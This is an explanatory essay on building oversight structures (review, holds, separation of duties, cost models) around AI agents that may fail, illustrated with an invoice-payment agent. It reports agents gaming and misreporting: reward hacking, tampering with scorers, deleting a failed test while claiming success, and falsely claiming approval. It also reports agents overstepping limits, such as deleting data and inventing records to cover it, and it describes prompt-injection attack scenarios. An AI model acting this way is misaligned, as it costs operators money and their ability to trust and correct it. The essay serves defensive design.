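# Designing oversight that catches the failures of AI agents without relying on trustworthy agents

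## Why build around agents that may fail

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or changing files, without a person approving every step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares an ordinary language model, which produces useful text on request, to a copilot, and an agent to an autopilot. The agent takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan and carries it out with limited human involvement. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025 to order groceries and book flights through a web browser. The best agents now do a passable job on around a fifth of a set of freelance tasks, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

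The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. A failure is any action or output that the operator would have rejected if fully informed.

That definition is deliberately broad. For example, a company might use an agent to compare each bill with its purchase order and send the money. The agent might misread a decimal point, take "clear the backlog by Friday" as permission to skip the comparison, or mark bills as matched whether or not they were, because its training rewarded matched bills. The company loses the same amount in each case and often cannot tell which failure occurred, so it needs safeguards that work for all three.

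### How often current agents fail

The failure rate depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that at the bottom of the ranking, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

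This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, where the agent satisfies whatever scores the task instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. Tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose all count as cheating. In one run, the agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that programmers reuse to save time. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

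TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If the invoice agent gets 100 chances in a day and takes each one independently with probability 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once that day is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, it is over 98%.

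These percentages can vary with the test, so an operator should not treat them as fixed properties of the models. On CheatBench, a different test run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. That was still the lowest rate in the article; the next lowest was 39%. Counts of cheating may also be too low. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read all of the tested models' reasoning and actions. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some of the cheating.

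Agents behave similarly in real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent, told to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. Others claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not.

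### Reliable groups with unreliable members

An agent that never fails may be a long way off. Operators can instead follow an idea much older than computers and build a group of agents, people and ordinary software that is more reliable than its members because it finds and corrects their failures.

David Hume, in his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He did not believe that every man was one, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation was that a man who serves his party is sure of its approval and soon stops caring what anyone else thinks. Because the maxim is a rule for design, an operator can follow it while thinking well of the agent.

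In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their Constitution, James Madison proposed arranging the offices of government so that each could check the others. Every officeholder would have the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison still treated elections as the primary control and called these checks "auxiliary precautions".

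John von Neumann studied failures that don't involve motives. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), he worked out how a machine could compute reliably even though each of its parts sometimes gives a wrong output at random. The simplest version runs three copies of a computation and sends their results to a component that outputs the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 2.8% when η is 10%.

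The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the error after the vote is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each checker fails with probability ε, repeated voting holds the error at a stable level slightly above ε, as long as ε is below 1/6 and the copies start out right sufficiently more often than wrong. If ε is above 1/6, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. Voting this way can't bring the error below ε, because the last checker can itself fail. With ε at 1%, the error settles at about 1.03%. Von Neumann got below this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines instead of one, which takes far more hardware.

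This argument depends on agents making errors independently. AI agents that share a model or training data tend to make correlated errors, meaning they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, so three agreeing votes from such agents are little more reliable than one.

Groups of agents also add failures of their own. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, want engineers to borrow from the study of human organisations, but they count an organisational principle as constructive only if it raises the system's expected performance, over a set of tasks, above that of a baseline principle. Adding agents can easily fail this test. Specialised agents may coordinate badly, and Xian and colleagues consider systems of agents considerably easier to manipulate than a single model. Agents also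 keep to their assigned roles inconsistently over a long exchange. For example, an invoice checker may drift into helping the payer clear its queue instead of checking the invoices.

### Six structures and three jobs

Institutions have turned the idea into a handful of structures. For the invoice agent they would look like this:

- Divided authority, or separation of duties, splits a task so that no single party can both start and complete it: one agent prepares the payment and someone else releases it.
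- Escrow holds money, or an action, until stated conditions hold, such as the warehouse confirming that the goods arrived.
- Review checks a piece of work before it takes effect, as when a clerk compares the bill with the order before the money leaves.
- Records preserve what the agent saw and did, ideally in a tamper-evident log, which exposes any later change or deletion.
- An audit is an examination of finished work and its records, usually a sample, by someone who did not do the work.
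- Peer review is checking by parties of the same standing as the one who did the work, for instance a second payment agent that redoes the first one's matching.

Preventing a failure, detecting it and recovering from it are separate jobs, and a structure can be good at one and useless for the others. If the agent's bank credentials only allow payments to known suppliers, it cannot pay a fraudster's new account, even if nobody notices the attempt. An audit in March that finds a duplicate payment from January is too late to prevent it, but it helps if the supplier will refund the money or the company changes its process. Escrow gives a reviewer time to look for errors while the payment is still easy to cancel, but it doesn't detect them itself.

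Public reports from users give a rough indication of how much recovery can do. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, used a language model to sort 3,607 incidents that users had described in public posts. About 41% involved no real damage, and 38% involved a loss that the user could recover. Another 17% took substantial effort or expense to fix, and 3.4%, or 121 incidents, did irreversible or critical harm. These shares are rough because nobody verified the reports, and people may well post about disasters more readily than about near misses (failures that somebody caught or reversed before they did harm). Still, noticing in time would have been enough for most of these incidents, while the 121 most serious ones needed prevention, or at least a hold before the agent acted.

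### Kolt's objection

People designed most of these structures for other people, and Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, sees that as the trouble. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hands work to an agent who knows more about the work, has some discretion over how to do it and may not be loyal. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must ask for consent, whether it can pass part of the job to other agents and how the user would find out if it did.

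The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three might be ineffective against AI agents, which operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

The invoice case illustrates this. A human payments clerk wants to keep the job and stay out of court. The agent has no salary to lose, so it is not obvious how Madison's mechanism, which relies on ambition, would restrain it. A supervisor can ask the clerk why a payment went out and judge the answer, whereas the agent's explanation may have little to do with what produced the payment. There is also time to review the forty payments one clerk makes in a day, but not those made by a thousand copies of an agent.

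Kolt seems largely right about incentives and enforcement, at least for the agent itself. A lawsuit can still influence the operator or the company that built the model, and Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability, among other principles. But several of the six structures never depended on deterrence. A payment limit blocks a large transfer whatever the agent is pursuing. The clerk who compares a bill with an order does not need to interpret the agent's reasoning, and if payment is held until the clerk approves it, the agent's speed matters much less. Scale is a harder problem, because more agents mean more held payments, and a reviewer who faces a thousand of them a day will probably start approving them without checking.

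*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent AI model evaluator METR, offers some direct evidence on monitoring. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived someone, and 5 in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases, if operators applied it. This is encouraging, but an agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in such a collection.

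### Better agents or better structures

Someone could accept all this and still conclude that only better agents solve the problem. Gray Swan attributes much reward hacking to training, where a model that earns rewards for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. On this view, the solution is to fix the training, because a clever enough agent can get around any oversight structure. Robert Moses never won an election, yet he ran New York's parks, bridges and highways for decades, partly by drafting the laws that defined his own powers. An agent more capable than its checkers might similarly get around their oversight.

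The figures give this view some support. If an agent fails in a share p of runs and a check catches a share c of those failures, the share of runs with an uncaught failure is p(1 − c). Gemini 3.8 Flash fails in 62.8% of runs, and with a check that catches 90% of failures, about 6.3% of runs still go wrong unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra fails in only 0.8% of runs with no check at all, so the check does not make up for the difference between the agents. But the same check would cut Astra's uncaught failures from 0.8% to 0.08% of runs. It therefore makes more sense to treat better agents and better structures as complements than as rivals, even if one of them is the easier place to start for a given job.

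A lower failure rate reduces uncaught failures proportionally only if the catch rate holds steady, and it may not. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. Suppose an operator replaces an agent that fails 4.1% of the time with one that fails 0.8% of the time, but the remaining failures are subtler and the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%. The rate of uncaught failures barely changes, from 0.41% to 0.40%, even though the new agent fails about a fifth as often. The operator would see only that caught failures fell from 3.7% to 0.4%, which would suggest a large improvement.

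Structures also affect which agents an operator needs. A single agent that chooses among all the tools and uses them itself has to run on a highly capable model, which Xian and colleagues think raises the chance of misaligned behaviour. Dividing the work allows simpler agents with narrower powers. For example, the invoice company could give the matching to an agent that has no access to the bank.

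## Deciding which failures are worth catching

Checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of a bank's customer service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. These are a consultancy's estimates for one kind of agent, and McKinsey expects oversight to cost less where the work is more predictable. In customer onboarding, it expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of runs, which means someone has to choose which runs they review.

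### Listing what can go wrong

The operator can start by listing the agent's possible actions, which is easier than listing its possible failures because the agent has a finite set of tools and credentials. The operator can then ask how each action could go wrong. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives five categories to consider: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The invoice agent could pay the wrong amount, skip a required approval, always pay small suppliers last, send one supplier's prices to another, or overload the bank's system with requests.

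The list should cover everything the agent can do, including actions nobody plans to request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. A company that had listed only "approves purchases" would have missed the contract changes.

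Each failure then needs four ratings: how often it happens, what it costs, whether the company can reverse it, and how long it would take anyone to notice. For the invoice agent, with invented numbers, the list might begin like this:

| Failure | Frequency | Average loss | Reversible? | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 50 a month | $240 | If the supplier agrees | Weeks; perhaps never for an overpayment |
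| Duplicate payment | 30 a month | $400 | If the supplier agrees | A month, at the next statement |
| Payment for goods that never arrived | 20 a month | $300 | Sometimes | Three months, at the stock count |
| Large payment to a fraudster's account | 1 a year | $500,000 | No | Six weeks, when the real supplier complains |

The loss is what remains after the company has recovered what it can.

How long a failure goes unnoticed matters because failures repeat. An agent that misreads one supplier's weekly bill will misread it 52 times in a year if nobody notices, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that many copies of one agent can repeat the same flaw identically. Human fraud gives some idea of how much late detection can cost. In the 2,402 cases behind *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners,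 the typical scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $40,000 for schemes caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted over five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Thieves hide their work, so an agent's plain mistakes should surface sooner, but a mistake that nobody looks for can also last a long time.

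### What it takes to undo a mistake

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A misdirected payment fails the second and third, because the company needs the recipient's cooperation to recover the money and the recipient may have already spent it. A refund is compensation, which Waghmare and Sufi class separately from restoration because it can leave some loss.

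Even with a good backup, an agent's action can become irreversible over time. In file tests, restoring the saved copy also erased legitimate changes that another writer had made after the agent's edit.

Their scale runs from R0, for actions that only read, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. They labelled 115 of 536 agent tools as R4. Sufi then re-rated a selection, with an AI system proposing most of the ratings. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were higher. These ratings are clearly matters of judgement, so an operator would do well to have two people rate each tool separately and use the more cautious rating.

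Agents seem to take irreversible actions much less often than their tools would allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify about a million tool calls, and Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, an operator could hold every irreversible action for review and leave over 99% of the agent's tool calls alone. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and the irreversible share would be far higher for an agent that only sends money.

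*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into twelve classes. It classifies moving funds as irreversible, blocking a card as partially reversible, and changing permissions as irreversible and "risk-amplifying".

Rating failures by whether they can be reversed can't replace rating them by loss. Deleting the order database may close the warehouse for a day even if the data can be fully restored, while a $40 overpayment may be trivial even if the money can't be recovered.

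### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Rating actions one at a time misses the failures that come from combining them. Suppose a thief emails the invoice agent a new bank account for a supplier that is owed $90,000. The agent updates the supplier's record, as its permissions allow. It can pay up to $10,000 without approval, so it sends ten payments of $9,000, all against a genuine order. Each step is within the rules, but the thief receives the full $90,000 because the limit applies only to single payments, not to their total.

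Errors also carry forward into later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order too much or too little stock. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and no errors are corrected, the whole task comes out right only about 82% of the time.

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that people approve operations while the harm builds up in outcomes, so a record could show 47 approvals without showing where they lead. One of Huang's cases is Replit's coding agent, which worked acceptably for eight days, then deleted 1,206 executive records and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. The argument is sound, but the case illustrates it poorly, since a simple rule against mass deletion could have stopped the deletion on its own.

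A check can take an agent's earlier steps into account. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once an agent has read data, asks for approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have paused 18 of the harmful actions, while the guard would have paused all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule, which is a very small increase for 11 more catches. All 11 depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak, and the recordings came from a single older model, so the result may not carry over to other agents.

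The operator's list therefore needs some entries for outcomes, such as the total paid to one supplier in a day or any payment that follows a change of bank account. When several agents share the work, Hsu and colleagues recommend testing them as one system, because one agent can retrieve data, another can build the transaction and a third can submit it, even though no single agent could do all three.

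### What a check costs and what it saves

With the list in hand, the operator can compare checks by their total cost:

total cost = cost of checking + losses from missed failures + cost of false alarms and delay

A false alarm is correct work that a check stops or flags. Suppose F of the agent's actions fail in a month and each failure loses L. The operator checks n actions at a cost of k each, m of the failures are among those n, and the check catches a share c of them. If D is the cost of false alarms and delay, then

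T = kn + L(F − cm) + D

A check is worth having when the losses it prevents, cmL, exceed kn + D.

In the invoice example, suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, 1% of them are wrong, and a wrong payment loses $300 on average. Without checks, the company loses $30,000 a month. Suppose also that review costs $4 per payment and catches 80% of errors.

Reviewing every payment costs $40,000 and catches 80 errors, which saves $24,000. The company would be better off letting the errors through. But errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 payments, such as those to new suppliers or with handwritten bills, contain 60 of the 100 errors. Reviewing only these costs $4,000 and catches 48 errors, which saves $14,400. Halving the agent's error rate would save $15,000 without any review, not counting the cost of the improvement.

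False alarms make full review look even worse. Suppose the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of correct payments, at $50 each in staff time and late fees:

| Option | Checking | Missed errors | False alarms | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Review everything | $40,000 | $6,000 | $24,750 | $70,750 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000 | $4,000 | $15,600 | $2,350 | $21,950 |
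| Halve the error rate | $0 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 plus the improvement |
| Halve it and review the riskiest 1,000 | $4,000 | $7,800 | $2,425 | $14,225 plus the improvement |

The last row assumes that the riskiest 1,000 payments still contain 60% of the errors. Review then saves only $775 a month, so a company that improves its agent should recalculate whether its old checks are still worth paying for.

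If we ignore false alarms, a review breaks even when the chance of an error is $4 ÷ (0.8 × $300), or about 1.7%. The average payment, at 1%, is below this threshold. The riskiest 1,000 payments, at 6%, are well above it, and the other 9,000, at 0.44%, are well below it.

Whether the review saves money depends on how well the company can pick out the risky payments. If the chosen 1,000 held only 10 errors, no better than a random draw, the review would cost $4,000 to save $2,400. The gains from targeting vary in practice. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) studied the related problem of using human labels to correct AI estimates. Targeting the labels matched the accuracy of spreading them evenly with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one case and 4.5% fewer in another. An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM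 Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The example also treats each error as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which unreviewed errors feed one another. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one of them and β the strength of the spread, the cost per action is

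T(a) = k(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

When β is zero, the best policy is to review everything if h exceeds k and nothing otherwise. When errors spread and h is below k, the unreviewed share that minimizes total cost is (k − h)/(2βh), or everything if that comes out above 1. An unreviewed invoice payment has an expected harm of $3, and reviewing it costs $4, so with no spread the company should review nothing. With β at 1.5, the model's illustrative value rather than a measurement, the company should leave only a ninth of payments unreviewed, assuming the reviewer catches every error. The model still suggests that changes to the supplier record deserve review much sooner than payments do, because a wrong bank account in the record misdirects every later payment, while a wrong payment mostly stays a single error.

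### Rare large losses

The last failure in the list is a single irreversible $500,000 error each year. Its expected cost is about $41,700 a month, more than all the routine errors combined.

This brings the plan to review everything closer to paying for itself. If the $4 review caught 80% of these errors too, it would save another $33,300 a month, or $57,300 in total. That is more than the $40,000 cost of checking, but less than the $64,750 combined cost of checking and false alarms. The $57,300 is also optimistic, because the 80% catch rate is for ordinary mistakes. A clerk who compares a bill with its order has no reason to notice that the bank account belongs to a thief. Reviewing only the riskiest 1,000 payments may miss the dangerous one too, if the company ranked payments by how often similar ones are wrong.

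A separate check is much cheaper. Suppose an employee phones the supplier, on a number already on file, about every payment that is above $50,000 or goes to a recently changed account. With 50 such payments a month and a cost of $40 a call, the check costs $2,000 a month. If it stops 90% of the large errors, it saves $37,500.

If such errors happen at random, once a year on average, about 37% of years will have none, so a first year without one is weak evidence that the company is safe. The $41,700 monthly cost is an average. Most months cost nothing, but a single error costs half a million dollars, which a small company might not survive.

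Losses from human fraud are similarly lopsided. ACFE reports a median loss of $104,000 per case but an average of $1,457,000, and a fifth of cases exceeded $1 million. The smaller half of the cases therefore account for less than 4% of the money. A company that judged its controls by the number of frauds they stopped could do well on that measure and still lose nearly as much money as it would have without them. Agent errors may be distributed differently.

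### Assigning each action a check

An operator can turn all this into a procedure:

1. Group the agent's possible actions into classes with similar losses and reversibility, splitting them by amount and recipient where these matter. Remove any action that the agent does not need.
2. Rate the failures in each class, and add the harmful sequences.
3. Put a hold on any class where a single failure would be both irreversible and too large to accept, however rare it is. For a large payment, the hold could last until the phone call to the supplier.
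4. For the other classes, review each action if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review and its false alarms.
5. Where review does not pay, examine a sample afterwards if failures could otherwise go unnoticed for long. Leave the class unchecked if its failures are cheap, easy to reverse and quick to surface.

The invoice agent can read bills without a check if the data stay inside the company. The company samples routine payments to established suppliers and reviews the riskiest 1,000. It puts a hold on changes to bank details and on payments above $50,000. The agent should not be able to raise its own payment limit.

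Some actions leave no time for review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, but also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time for review, the operator has to set limits on the action in advance or not let the agent take it.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's collection of cases, similarly scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, and a selection of these is audited later. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Dayos puts "access requests" in the first group and "permission modifications" in the last, though granting access often means modifying a permission.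 Because these categories overlap, a dangerous request could be classed as a harmless one and handled without approval.

Official advice is more cautious than the cost model. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out the invoice agent. Reid and colleagues accept a higher failure rate with fewer controls where the potential harm is minor. That seems the better rule for small payments, since approving all 10,000 would cost more than the errors do. IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which would have much the same effect. A company may still want a check that costs more than it saves because a law or an auditor requires it. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues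 in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should at least be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. The procedure therefore needs a default for whatever the list omits. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any action it does not recognise in R4, the most cautious class. An operator can similarly hold every unlisted action until someone has rated it, and re-rate the list whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or credential.

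## Dividing authority so that no agent acts alone

A hold on a $60,000 payment achieves little if the agent that prepared the payment can also lift the hold. Any check an operator assigns to an action works only if the agent cannot get around it. Long before computers, accountants addressed this problem with separation of duties, so that a thief needs an accomplice and a mistake has to get past a second person.

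### The four duties in accounting

A payment involves four duties: authorising it, sending it, recording it in the books, and reconciling the books by comparing them with other records. The University of North Texas' *Procedures for Segregation of Duties* defines the duties similarly, but replaces sending with "custody", or control over the assets. Its definition of reconciliation includes following up on discrepancies, without which the comparison is pointless.

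Combining these duties creates predictable opportunities for fraud. A clerk who authorises and sends payments can pay a friend's company. A clerk who sends payments and keeps the books can take money and record it as postage. Both schemes are much harder to hide if someone else reconciles the books against statements that come straight from the bank.

Official rules vary in strictness. Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, managers at federal agencies should consider separating authority, custody and accounting. The Saudi central bank's *Segregation of Functions* (2019), a rule for branches of foreign banks, is looser. It forbids giving one person unrestricted authority to do all four of the following: initiate a transaction, commit the bank to it, make the payment and account for it. A branch could still give one employee any three of those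 powers.

The evidence that separating duties matters comes largely from failures. In its draft *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators, concluded that a lack of separation had played a major role in significant bank losses. The committee studied banks that had run into trouble, so its conclusion doesn't show how many healthy banks had the same weakness.

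### Dixon, Illinois

Rita Crundwell handled all the finances of Dixon, a city of about 15,700 people, from 1983 until her arrest in 2012. She stole $53.7 million, or about $3,400 per resident, and a federal judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison. These facts come from two Justice Department press releases, *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012) and *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*.

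In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She moved money between the city's real accounts, then into the secret one, and spent it on her horse-breeding business and other things. On one day in September 2009 she wrote two city cheques totalling $350,000, deposited them in a city account for building projects, and wrote a $350,000 cheque from that account to "Treasurer", which she paid into the secret account. She then used $225,000 of it to pay for a horse.

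Crundwell forged 159 invoices from the State of Illinois to show Dixon's auditors, including one for a $350,000 sewer project to match that day's cheque. An auditor who compared the two would have found that they agreed, because she had written both. She also collected the city's mail so that nobody else would see the secret account's statements, and had a relative or colleague set her letters aside when she was away. When the city ran short of money, she blamed the state for paying late.

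The scheme ended because she took a long holiday. In 2011 she added 12 weeks of unpaid leave to her four paid weeks. The employee standing in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements, and one was for an account the mayor had never heard of.

A second or third auditor working from Crundwell's invoices would probably have missed the theft too. The stand-in found it by getting records that Crundwell had not written or filtered. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only an invoice agent's summaries of bills has nothing independent to check them against. The reviewer needs the original bill from the mail server, the delivery record from the warehouse and the balance from the bank, all through routes that the agent cannot edit. An operator can also deliberately repeat what happened by chance in Dixon, by occasionally giving a week of the work to a different agent that starts from the original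 records.

### Checking afterwards or watching throughout

Banks commonly apply separation of duties through a maker-checker rule. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. The bank's software enforces the rule by rejecting an approval from the login that entered the transaction. Regulators often call the broader idea the "four-eyes" principle. In the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework*, the principle covers separation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

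The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is more demanding. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a US nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must understand the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), leaving one person alone with an opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if that person does nothing. Two people who both have only interim certification may not form a team, and the person controlling entry to a restricted area may not team up with somebody inside it. The Air Force evidently thinks two people can check each other only if they are competent and their positions keep them apart.

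The right version depends on when the agent can do harm. A draft payment is harmless until someone releases it, so one approval at the end is enough. An agent repairing a live customer database can do damage at any step, so approving its finished work would come too late. The operator would have to check each change as the agent makes it, or have the agent work on a copy.

### Clark and Wilson's rules for computers

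Computer security in the 1980s drew heavily on military ideas about secrecy, which concern who may read what. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses instead give priority to preventing improper changes to their data. Four computing and security bodies held a workshop that October in response to their paper, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

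In the Clark-Wilson model, nobody edits protected data directly. People can change it only by running approved programs, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. For example, a program that records a payment would reduce the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by the same amount. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data. If that list is A, then user u may run program p on data d only if

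(u, p, d) ∈ A

The list must respect separation of duties, and anyone who certifies a program or decides who can use it cannot run it. Each program logs enough to reconstruct what it did. A program that takes in untrusted material, such as a supplier's bill, must either convert it into valid data or reject it.

Separation can be fixed or can vary by transaction. With fixed roles, some clerks only prepare payments and others only release them. The more flexible rule is that for each payment x,

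preparer(x) ≠ releaser(x)

so a clerk may prepare one payment and release another, but never do both for the same one. This makes better use of a small staff. It also lets two clerks approve each other's payments all day, which matters a good deal once the clerks are agents.

The model suits agents because it doesn't depend on how users reach their decisions. Even an unpredictable agent can run only the programs on its list. But the protection depends on what those programs allow, so a tool that can send any amount to any account formally fits the model but provides little protection.

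### Splitting the invoice agent's job

For the invoice company, the division might look like this:

| Party | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing agent | Read bills, orders and delivery records; propose a payment | Reach the bank or edit supplier records |
| Employee in charge of supplier records | Change a supplier's bank details | Propose or release payments |
| Gate (ordinary software) | Approve a proposal, refuse it or refer it to a person | Propose payments |
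| Payment program | Send an approved payment | Choose the amount or recipient |
| Reconciling agent | Compare orders with the bank's own statements | Change either |

Each party has its own credentials and only the access its part requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. A thief's email can still fool the preparing agent into believing a supplier has a new bank account, but the agent can no longer change the supplier's record and then pay the thief. The employee could still make the change by mistake, so the phone call to the supplier remains useful.

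Authority is divided only if each agent's credentials limit it to its own duties. If five agents have different job titles but share one bank password, any of them can act alone. An administrator who can grant any credential can quietly recombine the duties, so large changes to permissions should also require a second approver.

Agents make it cheaper to separate duties. A firm with one bookkeeper cannot divide four duties among its staff, and GAO lets managers use alternative controls where separation isn't practical. But the same firm can give several programs separate credentials at little cost, and its owner can read the bank statement.

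The gate should be ordinary software with written rules, outside the model. It can check that the bank account matches the supplier record, that the purchase order exists and that the day's total is below a limit, and no persuasive message will change the result. It can't judge whether the goods were worth the price, so anything that needs such judgement has to go to a reviewer.

An approval should also cover one exact action. Suppose the gate approves a $9,000 payment to a particular account for a particular bill. If the approval is a note marked "approved", the agent might attach it to a payment of $90,000, or use it twice. The gate can instead compute a digest of the payment, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the payment changes. The payment program recomputes the digest immediately before paying and refuses to pay if it differs. If it matches, the program makes the payment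 and marks the approval as used.

### A measured version

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested this kind of structure for agents that run commands and change files. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and no reply from the person counts as refusal. An executor checks the approval again before running anything, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, its 17 rules or the log. The system is 1,635 lines of code.

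The benchmark has 313 cases, of which 54 are legitimate tasks. The others include harmful actions, attempts to misuse approvals and deliberately broken components. Jing fixed the cases before testing any version of the system and calculated the main success rate on 117 attack cases:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
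| Simple rule-based gate | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Divided roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Divided roles and a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

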